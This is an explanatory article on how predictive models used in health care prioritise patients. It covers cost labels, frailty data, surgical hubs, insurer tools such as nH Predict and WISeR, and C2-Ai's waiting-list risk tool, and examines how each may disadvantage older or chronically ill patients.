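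A one-year cost label seems more likely to raise the scores of dying patients than to lower them. They have less time to accrue costs, but the high cost of care near death probably outweighs this. Hazra and colleagues estimated that people aged 80 to 84 cost £10,027 in their last year of life and £2,579 in any other year. Studies cited by Kocot and colleagues estimated that half to two-thirds of hospital spending in the last year of life falls in the final three months. If half of the £10,027 falls in that period, someone who dies three months after joining a list still costs about £5,000, nearly twice as much as someone who survives the full year.

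The balance changes with the time horizon, the period over which the model counts an outcome. If the label is cost over five years, a survivor who costs £2,579 a year has a label of £12,895. A patient who dies at the end of the first year has a label of £10,027. The sicker patient now has the lower label only because there were fewer years in which to spend money.

Analysts can also create the problem when they prepare the data. If they drop everyone without a full year of records, they lose the patients who died, who were often the most expensive, and the model will underestimate the cost of severe illness. Johnston and colleagues avoided this by keeping patients who died and converting their bills to a yearly rate, according to *Addition of claims-based frailty index enhances current Medicare cost prediction model* on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. At a yearly rate, £5,000 spent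 in three months counts as £20,000.

### Conditions that disable people but cost little

Some conditions greatly reduce a person's independence but cost the health service little. Hazra and colleagues counted 11 impairments common in old age, including falls, incontinence, poor sight, hearing loss and musculoskeletal pain. After allowing for comorbidities such as heart disease and diabetes, they estimated that having one to three of these impairments raised costs by about 6% among people who used health care, a difference that could be due to chance. Having one to three comorbidities raised costs by about 60%.

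Until it is replaced, a worn-out hip costs little to treat. The person takes painkillers and sees a GP a few times, but may be unable to climb the stairs. Maureen's predicted cost did not depend on how bad her hip was, so a neighbour of the same age with a much worse hip but a healthy heart would score lower and wait longer.

In that comparison the cost label favours the patient with chronic illness, arguably too much. It would disadvantage someone whose chronic illness was poor sight or early dementia, because those conditions add little to the cost of care. A cost label can therefore move people with expensive chronic illnesses ahead of people whose illnesses are just as disabling but cost less to treat.

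### Frailty that the records miss

Severe loss of function adds a lot to health care costs. In Hazra and colleagues' model, four to six impairments raised costs by about 55%. Irish survey data show a much larger effect. *Formal health care costs among older people in Ireland* estimates that difficulty with two or more everyday tasks, such as shopping or managing money, added about €21,400 to a person's costs, compared with about €2,200 for heart disease and about €3,600 for being 85 or over.

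A cost model could give such people high scores if it had the right inputs, but insurance claims and hospital records list diagnoses and procedures, and seldom show whether someone can get dressed without help. *Accuracy of diagnosis and health service codes in identifying frailty* compared the codes in about 3,100 Medicare patients' claims with clinical assessments. Of the patients assessed as frail, only 62% had at least one code that suggested frailty, and 38% had two or more. Of all the people with at least one such code, 69% were not frail.

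Medicare's formula for predicting a patient's annual cost uses age, diagnoses and other characteristics, but not frailty. Johnston and colleagues tested it on 16,535 Medicare patients living in the community between 2006 and 2013. When they added a frailty index calculated from claims, the average prediction rose by $7,915 for mildly frail patients and by $16,449 for moderately or severely frail patients. The new predictions were closer to actual costs on average. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the original formula had underestimated costs for both groups and overestimated them for robust patients.

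The original formula underestimated the cost of the frailest patients by $16,449. Their actual cost was $44,586, so the formula would have predicted about $28,000, nearly five times the average cost of a robust patient. Despite this large error, the frailest patients would rank above most other people, but below some whose true costs were lower than theirs.

More detailed information on diagnoses only partly helps. *Effect of frailty on resource use and cost for Medicare patients* examined 3.7 million people aged 65 and over who had private insurance on top of Medicare. After adjustment for age, sex and where they lived, frail patients cost $23,117 more than robust ones over the following nine months. Adding comorbidities, earlier hospital stays and medicines to the model reduced the difference to $10,690. A model with a fairly full medical history therefore failed to account for nearly half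 of the extra cost of frailty. The study excluded people with cancer or the lasting effects of a stroke, so the gap may differ in a population that includes them.

Adding patients' own reports of functional impairment and a measure of frailty also makes cost predictions more accurate than using claims alone, according to a study summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Self-reported functional impairment and frailty improve the prediction of healthcare expenditures* (2023). In the study, men with a functional impairment cost between $2,093 and $9,627 more than men without it, depending on the impairment. For women the range was $2,632 to $6,065.

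Some of this information already exists outside hospital systems. Doctors in England use GP records to identify people at risk of moderate or severe frailty, according to the *Frailty project summary* from ASPE, a planning office in the US health department. RAND's *Reviewing, Refining, and Validating Claims-Based Algorithms of Frailty and Functional Impairment* recommends adding a frailty score to claims data. A hospital's model can use such a score only if the hospital holds the data.

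### Underpredicting cost is not the same as understating need

When a model underpredicts what frail people cost, better inputs can correct it, but they cannot fix a label that understates what people need. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction between prediction errors and measurement errors for predictive models in general.

The two errors add up. Take £1,000 per point as the standard rate $r$, and write $N$ for need, $Y$ for actual cost and $\hat{Y}$ for predicted cost. The amount by which a score falls short of a patient's need is

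$$rN - \hat{Y} = (rN - Y) + (Y - \hat{Y}).$$

The 82-year-old in the invented example has a need of 6, worth £6,000 at the standard rate, and an actual cost of £4,200. Suppose the model has no data on this patient's frailty and predicts only £3,500, which is £2,500 below the £6,000. Of that gap, £1,800 arises because the health service spends less on older people, and £700 because the model lacks the frailty data. Adding a frailty index could recover the £700, but the £1,800 would remain even if the model predicted cost perfectly.

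Chronic illnesses that the model already has as inputs show the difference most clearly. When analysts fit a weighted sum by least squares, the errors satisfy

$$\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i) = 0$$

for every input $j$. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 for patients with heart failure and 0 for everyone else, the errors for heart failure patients add up to zero. The model can't underpredict their average cost in the records used to fit it. A cost check on patients with heart failure would therefore find nothing wrong, even if half of them had gone without treatment they needed. Frailty has no such protection when it isn't an input, and that is why Johnston and colleagues could find so large an error.

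Their result is good evidence that the Medicare formula underpredicts the cost of frail patients, but showing that the health system spends too little on them for their need would take an independent measure of need. Correcting the underprediction can even make any underspending worse. If surgeons operate less often on frail people than on others with equally bad hips, a model that includes frailty will predict lower costs for frail people and move them down the list. Adding the frailty index raised scores across Medicare as a whole because frailty raised costs there, but it might lower them on a list where most of the cost is the operation itself.

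Guerdan and colleagues also point out that decisions affect the outcomes used to train a model. The accounts show what each patient cost under the treatment doctors chose, but not what that patient would have cost under the treatment doctors rejected. More records of the same kind won't supply the missing costs.

### Has anyone tested a cost label by age?

No published audit seems to have compared how ill patients of different ages are at the same predicted cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for race. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care-management problem, but it too examines differences between Black and White patients.

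The existing audits are also poorly suited to detecting an effect of age. Patients in the original study were 51 on average, and the Milliman test matched Black and White patients by age, which removes the age difference that an age audit would need to examine. Such an audit would have to compare the health of people of different ages who had the same score, using a measure that doesn't depend on the care they had received, such as an interview about everyday tasks.

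Until somebody does this, the claim that a cost label disadvantages older people is partly an inference. The same arithmetic applies to age as to race. The effect could be more direct for age, because most cost models use age as an input and few use race.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap in spending between equally ill Black and White patients, but there is no comparable figure for 82-year-olds and 50-year-olds, so we can't use their estimate for the size of an age bias. The treatment evidence makes a bias plausible against people over 85 and against people of any age whose frailty or dementia is missing from the accounts. The evidence is much weaker for people in their 60s and 70s. Judge and colleagues found that this age group received more hip replacements relative to need than people in their 50s, so a cost label might well give Maureen a small advantage over a 55-year-old with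 an equally bad hip.

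## What happens when the aim is to save money or operating time?

A hospital that wants to save money could use the same model as one that treats predicted cost as a sign of need, but it would put patients with the lowest predicted costs first instead of the highest. Maureen's age and heart failure would then count against her instead of helping her.

Daniel, another invented patient, is 55, has no other illnesses and has a slightly better hip than Maureen. They are competing for one operating slot. The model from the first example gives Daniel £1,500 plus £20 for each of his five years over 50, a total of £1,600. Maureen's score is £4,480, so she gets the slot if high scores have priority, but Daniel gets it if low scores do. The £2,880 difference comes entirely from Maureen's greater age, heart failure, diabetes and visit to A&E. Giving priority to low scores has the same effect as replacing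 $\hat{y}$ with $-\hat{y}$, which changes the sign of every weight in the model.

When the aim is to save money, the effect of undertreatment also reverses. If surgeons often declined to operate on people with heart failure, the lower bills would make Maureen look cheaper and move her up the list. She would probably still rank low, because sick people usually cost more even when they receive too little care.

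### Treating the quick cases first

Ranking by operating time has a similar effect. Suppose the surgeon operates one day a week, which is enough time for five patients like Daniel or three like Maureen, who needs longer in theatre. The list has 15 patients of each kind. These figures are invented and probably exaggerate the difference. The table gives the average wait in weeks.

| Order | Patients like Daniel | Patients like Maureen | Everyone |
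|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases first | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Complex cases first | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Either way, the surgeon treats the same 30 people in eight weeks. Taking the simple cases first cuts the average wait by a week, because the long operations then hold up fewer people. But patients like Maureen wait twice as long as they would if they went first.

Real waiting lists don't empty. If five more patients like Daniel join every week, a surgeon who always takes simple cases first will never reach Maureen. That surgeon replaces 260 hips a year, while one who treated only patients like Maureen would replace 156. The main argument for throughput is that when a hospital can't treat everyone, choosing quick cases gets 104 more people a new hip each year.

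Adding need to the calculation may not put Maureen back in front. If her need is 65 out of 100 and Daniel's is 50, a day spent on five patients like Daniel meets $5 \times 50 = 250$ points of need, while a day spent on three like Maureen meets $3 \times 65 = 195$. Her need would have to be above 83 for her to come first. A hospital that wants to relieve as much need as possible would accept that result, but one that puts the worst-off patient first would not.

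### Surgical hubs

The NHS applies this idea most widely through surgical hubs, whose staff and operating theatres are reserved for planned surgery and can't be diverted to emergencies. Most hubs focus on "high-volume, low-complexity" operations. THIS Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, describes these as fairly simple, non-urgent procedures that don't need an overnight stay, although hubs also replace hips and knees. RCS England, the surgeons' professional body, notes that some hubs support complex surgery instead. The University of Birmingham's *England's Elective Surgical Hubs managing one in seven procedures* reports that hubs performed 385,482 elective procedures in 2024–25, 14.1% of the total.

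Hubs usually choose patients by clinical guidelines rather than a predictive model. Many use the ASA grade, an anaesthetist's rating of general health in which 1 means healthy, 2 mild illness, 3 severe illness and 4 illness that constantly threatens life. *Predicting red blood cell transfusion for primary hip and knee arthroplasty* describes regional hubs as a strategy for healthy adults with grades 1 and 2. Maureen would probably be a 3. The paper also plans how a hub and its surrounding hospitals could share the work, using a model that predicts which joint replacement patients will need a blood transfusion.

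The programme's leaders have tried to widen access. For *Understanding implementation of the 'high volume, low complexity' surgical hubs programme*, Lampard, Scantlebury and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had helped develop or run the programme. One described touring the country to persuade hospitals to accept patients with grades 3 and 4, "one anaesthetist at a time". So whether a hub accepts Maureen may depend on which town it is in. Nearly all the interviewees were enthusiastic about hubs, and none was a patient a hub had refused.

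Surgical hubs seem to increase the number of operations. Co, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of elective surgical hubs on elective surgery*, compared English hospital trusts that had hubs with an estimate of what would have happened without them, based largely on trusts that had none. In the first year after opening a hub, trusts did 21.9% more low-complexity surgery than expected, equivalent to 29,182 extra operations a year across 31 trusts. After the pandemic lockdowns, 23 trusts with older hubs did 11.2% more elective surgery of all kinds than expected, or about 51,000 extra operations a year.

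Whether Maureen gains from this depends on where the hub gets its surgeons. If it brings in extra staff, the 15 patients like Daniel go there and wait two weeks on average, while the original surgeon treats only the 15 like Maureen, who wait three. If the hub instead takes over the original surgeon's weekly list and does the simple cases first, patients like Maureen again wait six weeks on average. Co and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase at new hubs came from greater efficiency rather than extra resources.

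Total surgery at trusts with new hubs rose by about as much as low-complexity surgery, which suggests that the hubs did not displace more complex operations. But the estimate for total surgery ranged from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 13.7%, so some displacement remains possible. The study also classified operations by procedure rather than by how ill the patient was. Every hip replacement counted as low complexity, so the figures could rise even if hubs took only the healthier people on the hip list.

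Patients whom hubs don't accept stay at the main hospital, where emergencies can displace them. University of Birmingham researchers found that hubs kept up their monthly volume of surgery in winter while the volume at acute hospitals fell, probably because those hospitals cancelled planned operations to make room for emergency patients. Co and colleagues note that the NHS also typically sends easier procedures to private hospitals and keeps the more complex patients. None of this proves that complex patients now wait longer than they did before hubs opened, and Co and colleagues call for research on that group.

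More operations also don't always shorten the queue. Trusts that opened orthopaedic hubs between 2020 and 2024 replaced about 19% more hips and knees, but their average waits fell by only about 15 days, a change that could be due to chance. This may be because extra capacity attracts extra referrals. *Machine learning in patient flow* (El-Bouri, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research on waiting lists in which demand rose in proportion to supply.

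In some parts of England, local NHS purchasers have also made some patients above a set body mass index wait longer for a hip replacement, or refused them the operation until they lost weight. These policies are fixed rules and involve no prediction. *What effect have commissioners’ policies for body mass index had* recommends ending them, partly because they widen inequality, since patients who can afford private surgery can avoid the delay.

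### Predicted stays and missed appointments

Predictive models are more common in scheduling. El-Bouri and colleagues reviewed machine learning for moving patients through hospitals, including models that forecast how long someone will stay. These forecasts help managers plan bed use, but a hospital short of beds could also use them to choose patients. If Daniel would probably go home the next day and Maureen would need four nights, four patients like him could use the bed in the time she would need it.

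Length of stay is an easy label to use because hospitals record when every patient arrives and leaves. They generally don't record a patient's priority, as El-Bouri and colleagues observe, so a model that saves beds is much easier to build than one that ranks people by need.

Length of stay also depends on more than illness. Some patients are well enough to leave but remain in hospital because nobody has arranged home care. A model trained on past stays would predict a longer stay for someone who lives alone, if its inputs indicated that they did. If the hospital gave priority to short stays, that person would wait longer for surgery because of a lack of home care. It is unclear whether any hospital orders its surgical list this way.

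Other models predict who will miss an appointment. El-Bouri and colleagues describe one that used patients' histories to predict attendance at planned hospital appointments, and another whose predictions fed into the schedule. Hospitals can use such predictions to double-book, giving two people the same slot in the hope that only one will come.

If two patients booked into the same slot each have a 40% chance of missing it, and one's absence doesn't affect the other's, the chance that the slot goes to waste falls from 40% to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. But there is a $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ chance that both turn up, and then one has to wait or the clinician has to rush. Only people with a high predicted risk of missing appointments face this problem, including those who always come.

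Double-booking doesn't necessarily disadvantage older people. Younger adults generally miss more appointments, so a model that used age might double-book Daniel more often than Maureen. But chronic illness could count against Maureen. If she missed two appointments last year because she was in hospital with heart failure, a model that counted missed appointments but didn't include the reasons for them would rate her as likely to miss more.

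### Should people who could return to work go first?

A worker who is off sick while waiting for surgery loses earnings, and the state may lose tax revenue and have to pay benefits. Treating that person first could therefore save public money, even if the operation costs the same. In September 2024 Wes Streeting, as UK health secretary, announced that teams of surgeons would go first to 20 hospital areas with the highest numbers of people off work sick. This policy prioritises areas rather than individual patients, so a pensioner living in one of them could benefit too.

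Applied to individuals, the rule would put Maureen behind almost anyone with a job, however bad her hip was. It would also count against a 50-year-old whose other illnesses made a return to work unlikely. A hospital could apply the rule simply by asking patients whether they have a job. If it instead used a model to predict who would return to work, age and chronic illness would probably be among the most useful inputs.

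Less drastic versions already exist, such as the Spanish points system for obesity surgery, in which the effect on work is only one factor. A broader measure of usefulness might include unpaid care, so Maureen would gain points if she looked after a disabled husband. Even then, someone too ill to work or care for anyone would come last. Such a rule could also conflict with equality law.

The English waiting times by age show no obvious sign of a preference for workers.

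### nH Predict

Insurers also have to decide who gets limited care. Two systems in US Medicare, neither of which ranks a waiting list, show what may happen when insurers or their contractors gain by paying for less care.

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, using millions of past patients' records. Jang (2025), in *When Faulty AI Falls Into the Wrong Hands*, describes its use by UnitedHealthcare in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The tool's developer, naviHealth, has belonged since 2020 to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the company behind the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

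In November 2023, plaintiffs sued the insurer on behalf of older patients whose payments for this care had been cut off. They allege that the insurer used the forecast to override the patients' doctors and knew it was inaccurate, because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. A month later, two other plaintiffs sued Humana, another insurer, over the same tool.

The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, and people are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so it does not give the tool's error rate. The other denials were not necessarily right, since many patients in nursing facilities are too ill to appeal. Jang gives an appeal rate of 0.2%, but this comes from insurance plans sold on the public marketplaces, not from Medicare Advantage.

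There is stronger evidence of pressure on staff. According to Jang, the news site STAT obtained an internal document that set a 2022 target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 naviHealth tightened the target to under 1%, and a former employee said that missing it could lead to dismissal. If the 1% applied to each patient, someone with a forecast of 17 days could stay only about four hours longer than forecast. Even an excellent forecast can't be that exact, because patients who look alike in the records recover at different speeds. Jang also reports that the tool doesn't account for whether a patient has family support or a safe home to return to.

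UnitedHealth has denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. The staff targets cast some doubt on that account, because employees who may lose their jobs for departing from the guide have good reason to treat it as a rule.

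In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The judge did not decide whether the tool had caused wrongful denials. Medicare rules published in 2023 require Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on software that ignores them.

The tool seems to shorten stays. Optum's chief executive and co-authors wrote that naviHealth had cut time in nursing facilities by 15–25% and costs by more than 20% for each episode of care. These figures don't show whether the patients were ready to leave. As Jang argues, a tool built to lower costs may have worked as the insurer wanted.

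### WISeR

On January 1, 2026, the US government began a six-year pilot in traditional Medicare called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain and knee arthroscopy (keyhole surgery) for osteoarthritis. Doctors there can ask for approval before treatment (prior authorisation), or treat the patient first and face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies assess the requests and may use AI.

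The companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't end in a paid claim. Let $c$ be the value of the claim, $s$ the company's share and $q$ the chance that the patient or doctor gets the denial reversed. Before penalties and the cost of reviews, a denial is worth on average

$$s\,c\,(1-q)$$

to the company. The payment is therefore worth most when patients are least likely to challenge the decision, and very ill people may be among them.

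*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the government's defence of the pilot. It says the chosen services have a record of fraud, waste and overuse, and can hurt patients who don't need them. The pilot excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay. A clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and a company loses its payment if a patient wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce the pay of companies that make too many mistakes.

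Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in its early months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the trial's records. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients.

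CMS confirmed some of the administrative failures in its own letters. In February it told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days, according to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS also questioned a pattern of denials in Washington. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

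Waits appear to have grown in Washington State. A hospital association there surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and the Office of Senator Cantwell reported the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. The hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The survey was small, and the hospitals and the senator, who opposed the scheme, had an interest in the result.

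The best evidence on treatment compares the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that, in the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) notes that the data also included people outside Medicare, whom the rules don't cover. The drop among Medicare patients may therefore have been larger.

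It is not yet clear whether the missing care was necessary. If most of it was unnecessary, patients avoided pointless procedures and Medicare saved money, as the government intended. But the 15% figure would be the same if people in pain had gone without injections that would have helped them.

### Can a tool harm older people without treating them worse?

Most people in Medicare are over 65, so WISeR and nH Predict mainly affect older people, who are harmed if either tool wrongly denies care. The evidence includes no comparable younger group, so this harm alone doesn't show that older people fare worse than younger people with the same need.

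A comparison with younger patients could even show older patients at an advantage. Private insurers have long required prior authorisation for many treatments for working-age Americans, while traditional Medicare rarely did. WISeR may therefore have worsened older patients' access to care while bringing it closer to what younger patients already had. To test for age bias, researchers would need to compare denials for older and younger people with equally strong medical grounds for the same treatment. They could test for harm without including younger patients, by comparing older patients' health with and without the tool.

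## How do tools that predict harm from waiting treat older and sicker patients?

A hospital can also rank patients by how much a delay would harm them. The tool is then trained to predict the extra risk of death or complications from waiting, instead of cost or operating time. Maureen's heart failure should move her up such a list if it makes delay more dangerous for her than for the other patients.

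The best-documented English tool of this kind comes from the Cambridge company C2-Ai. St Helens and Knowsley, an NHS hospital trust near Liverpool, began using it in 2020, according to Digital Health's *Cheshire and Merseyside ICS sign for region-wide AI deal* (2023). Two neighbouring trusts joined a pilot, and in September 2023 the regional health system, Cheshire and Merseyside, agreed to extend the tool to all nine of its acute trusts. The tool's names include PTL (for "patient tracking list"), COMPASS and RiskTriage. It gives each patient a score from 4 to 100, but surgeons still decide who goes first, according to National Health Executive's *Hospitals prioritise patients most in need of surgery and increase capacity*.

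### The surgical risk score underneath

The tool builds on POSSUM, the Physiological and Operative Severity Score for the enUmeration of Mortality and morbidity. According to the review *Perioperative risk scores*, Copeland and colleagues published POSSUM in 1991, using data on 1,372 people who had general surgery in Liverpool. They designed it for audit. A hospital that operates on very ill people will have more deaths than one that doesn't, and POSSUM lets auditors allow for this when they compare the two.

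POSSUM uses 12 facts about the patient's condition, including age, blood pressure and blood test results, and six about the operation. Each fact earns points, which add up to a physiological score $P$ and an operative score $O$. The predicted risk of death $p$ then follows from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bP + cO,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights that the developers fitted to past patients. A second equation of the same form predicts complications.

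In this equation, a given number of extra points multiplies everyone's odds of death by the same factor. If patients deteriorate by enough points to double their odds, a 0.5% risk of death rises by about half a percentage point, to about 1%, while a 10% risk rises by about eight percentage points, to about 18%. A model like this therefore tends to predict more harm from delay for people who are already old or ill.

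Hospitals don't have all 18 facts about a patient still waiting at home. One is whether pus or bowel contents have soiled the abdomen, which a surgeon may discover only during the operation. C2-Ai's tool uses the planned procedure, the patient's recorded illnesses and the time waited. It draws on more than 200 million records from 46 countries, according to NHS England's *Risk stratification of waiting lists in Cheshire & Merseyside*. It is unclear how the tool fills in the missing physiological facts.

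According to the project's slides, NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Technology to Risk Stratify Elective Waiting Lists*, the tool gives surgeons a suggested priority code for each patient, along with estimates of the risk of death, the overall risk of complications and the risk of any single complication above 2.5%. It also estimates how these risks would change if the hospital delayed surgery.

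### Why can this label favour people with chronic illness?

The harm from delay is $p_1 - p_0$, where $p_0$ is the patient's risk of death if the operation happens now and $p_1$ is the risk if it happens late. The table shows some of the project's predictions, with the difference in percentage points.

| Operation | Risk of death now | Risk if delayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal, low-risk patient | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3 |
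| Gallbladder removal, moderate-risk patient | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| Hernia repair | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| Disc surgery in the neck | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 |
| Bowel removal for cancer | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.0 |
| Repair of an aortic aneurysm | 2.3% | 36.0% | 33.7 |

Delay doubles the risk for the low-risk gallbladder patient and triples it for the moderate-risk patient. Because the moderate-risk patient also starts from a higher risk, their absolute increase is nearly five times as large. A surgeon who ranked the gallbladder list by harm from delay would operate on the moderate-risk patient first.

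Undertreatment distorts a label based on harm from waiting less directly than it distorts one based on cost, because a recorded diagnosis of heart failure raises a patient's predicted risk even if surgeons often decline to operate on people who have it.

Differences between diseases can affect the ranking more than differences between patients. An aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst, so almost anyone waiting for a repair would rank above almost anyone waiting for a hernia operation. Maureen's worn hip is very unlikely to kill her, and a label that counts only deaths and complications leaves out her pain and the fact that she can't climb stairs. National Health Executive reported that the tool also takes account of pain and social circumstances, though it is unclear how much they affect the ranking.

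The size of the predicted harm also depends on how likely an emergency is. C2-Ai's score compares a planned operation with an emergency one after the patient has deteriorated. If $r_P$ and $r_E$ are the risks of death in those two cases, and $q$ is the chance that waiting leads to an emergency, the expected harm is roughly

$$q\,(r_E - r_P).$$

As an invented example, suppose that Maureen's risk is 2% if her surgery is planned and 12% in an emergency, a gap of 10 points. A patient with gallstones has risks of 1% and 5%, a gap of 4 points. If the chance of an emergency is 2% for Maureen and 15% for the other patient, multiplying each gap by that chance gives an expected harm of 0.2 points for Maureen and 0.6 for the other patient. Maureen ranks first by the gap alone but second by expected harm. It is unclear whether the tool accounts for the chance of an emergency. If it doesn't, it could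 give older and sicker patients more priority than the danger of waiting justifies.

### The three-trust pilot

The pilot included 42,582 patients at St Helens and Knowsley, Warrington and Halton, and Liverpool University Hospitals. Only 20,496, or 48%, were waiting for a procedure that the tool covered. Another 26% were waiting for endoscopies or outpatient procedures, and 21% for other procedures the tool didn't cover. The rest were duplicate entries or had no recorded procedure. Coverage ranged from 32% of entries at St Helens to 69% at Liverpool.

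The tool predicted that a six-month delay would raise the risk of death for 5,076 patients, or 24.8% of those it scored, not of everyone on the lists. The increases ranged from 0.1% to 89.9%. Predicted mortality did not rise for the other three-quarters, so the tool gives surgeons no basis for ranking them.

The slides also group patients into bands by predicted risk of death now and after six months. The table uses the number of patients in each band to show how many would move into a higher one.

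| Risk of death now | Patients | Would move to a higher band | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 18,657 | 623 | 3% |
| 5–10% | 903 | 217 | 24% |
| 10–20% | 480 | 121 | 25% |
| 20–40% | 279 | 67 | 24% |
| 40–60% | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| 60–80% | 36 | 0 | 0% |

Patients with a current risk between 5% and 40% were about seven times as likely to move up a band as those below 5%. This supports the idea that the label favours sicker patients, up to a point. The bands are crude, since a patient whose risk rises from 0.3% to 3% stays in the lowest band, and patients in the top band can't move up. The slides don't break the results down by age.

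The tool's suggested priority code differed from the surgeon's for 15% of patients. *C2-Ai RiskTriage*, the company's entry in the government catalogue Digital Marketplace, describes up to 15% of patients as possibly in the "wrong" category. But a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, because the surgeon may have known about a patient's pain or a recent scan, or the tool may have picked up an illness that the surgeon overlooked. To find out, somebody would have to review the disputed cases without knowing which code came from the tool.

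### Patients with no earlier admission

The tool identifies a patient's other illnesses mainly from the codes hospitals record at each admission. Hospitals supply at least one year of these records. The tool treats patients with no earlier admission as having no significant comorbidity.

A tool that assumes patients with no recent hospital admissions have no chronic illness will often be right, since healthy people seldom stay in hospital. But GPs and outpatient clinics look after many people with diabetes, heart failure or lung disease for years without an admission. Suppose Maureen, who is 79 and has heart failure, is one of them. The tool would account for her age but score her as if her heart were healthy.

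If the tool mistakes a moderate-risk gallbladder patient for a low-risk one, the predicted increase in mortality falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3. That patient could then rank below someone no sicker whose illnesses were recorded during an overnight hospital stay last year.

The rule is likely to miss people whose GPs manage their illness well, and people who avoid hospital or struggle to get there. It can also miss people last admitted before the period the records cover, as Pilleron and colleagues' measure of fitness did. This problem affects age less, because hospitals have every patient's date of birth.

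The missing diagnosis also makes surgery look safer for Maureen than it is. Staff might then send her to a surgical hub that can't look after her, or leave her out of a programme that prepares high-risk patients for their operations.

### Is high risk a reason to hurry, to prepare or not to operate?

Rowan Pritchard Jones, a surgeon and the clinical lead for the Cheshire and Merseyside programme, told National Health Executive that the tool lets him bring forward patients "who have most to lose by waiting longer". How much a patient has to lose depends on the change in risk, $p_1 - p_0$. A surgeon deciding whether an operation is safe would look at $p_0$ instead, and the two measures can support opposite decisions.

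*A Pilot Study of Augmented Intelligence Risk-Based Stratification* (Jegatheeswaran and Tolley, 2022) describes a patient in London who joined the waiting list for thyroid removal in January 2020. The patient was coded P4, the least urgent clinical band, and waited more than a year, but C2-Ai's tool put the risk of death at 28.3% and of complications at 71.9%.

Jegatheeswaran and Tolley present this as a patient whose priority code did not reflect a high risk. Operating sooner would have been one response, but a surgeon might also hesitate to perform a non-urgent operation with a predicted risk of death above one in four. The delay doesn't seem to have raised that risk, because the highest predicted risk of death among the study's patients was 28.3% both at listing and after the wait. This patient would therefore come first in a ranking by $p_0$ but get no priority on grounds of mortality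 in a ranking by $p_1 - p_0$.

Some hospitals appear to have treated high risk as a reason to avoid surgery. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that helps spread new products through the health service, credits C2-Ai with switching two-thirds of the highest-risk patients to "non-surgical or safer pathways". This reportedly cut their use of intensive and high-dependency care by about 60%. The change may have been right for many of them, but these figures don't show how many still had an operation or how many had wanted one.

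Hospitals also use low predicted risk to choose which patients to send elsewhere. National Health Executive reported that private hospitals went from rejecting 60% of NHS patients to rejecting almost none, presumably because staff could pick healthier people to refer. The extra operating capacity then goes to healthier patients, as it does at many surgical hubs.

A third option is prehabilitation, or improving a patient's fitness before surgery. In February 2025, Mid Cheshire Hospitals (2025) announced that it would use AI to select higher-risk patients to receive 12 weeks of support through an app called Surgery Hero. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Cheshire and Merseyside work on waiting lists highlighted in Financial Times* describes Tim Ashcroft, 74, whom the programme identified as high risk while he waited for a stoma reversal (an operation to reconnect the bowel). Older patients may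 therefore benefit from a high score even if they don't have their operation sooner. But the invitation arrives by text or email, and some of the patients at greatest risk may not use a smartphone.

Sword Intelligence's *Intelligence Helps the NHS Prevent Surgical Complications*, a case study by the company that supplies the service, reports complications in 6% of prehabilitation participants at St Helens and Knowsley, compared with 21.1% of similar patients who chose not to take part. People who accept months of advice on diet and exercise may be more motivated, or well enough to follow it, so they might have had fewer complications anyway. A randomised trial would show how much of the difference comes from the programme.

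### How accurate are the predictions?

Health Innovation North West Coast, an NHS body that supported C2-Ai and the pilot, cites a study of 11,837 patients as evidence that the tool is accurate. The researchers compared its predictions with what happened to patients who had surgery at the three trusts between March 2021 and March 2022. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor:

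$$\text{AUC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{died}} > \hat{p}_{\text{survived}}).$$

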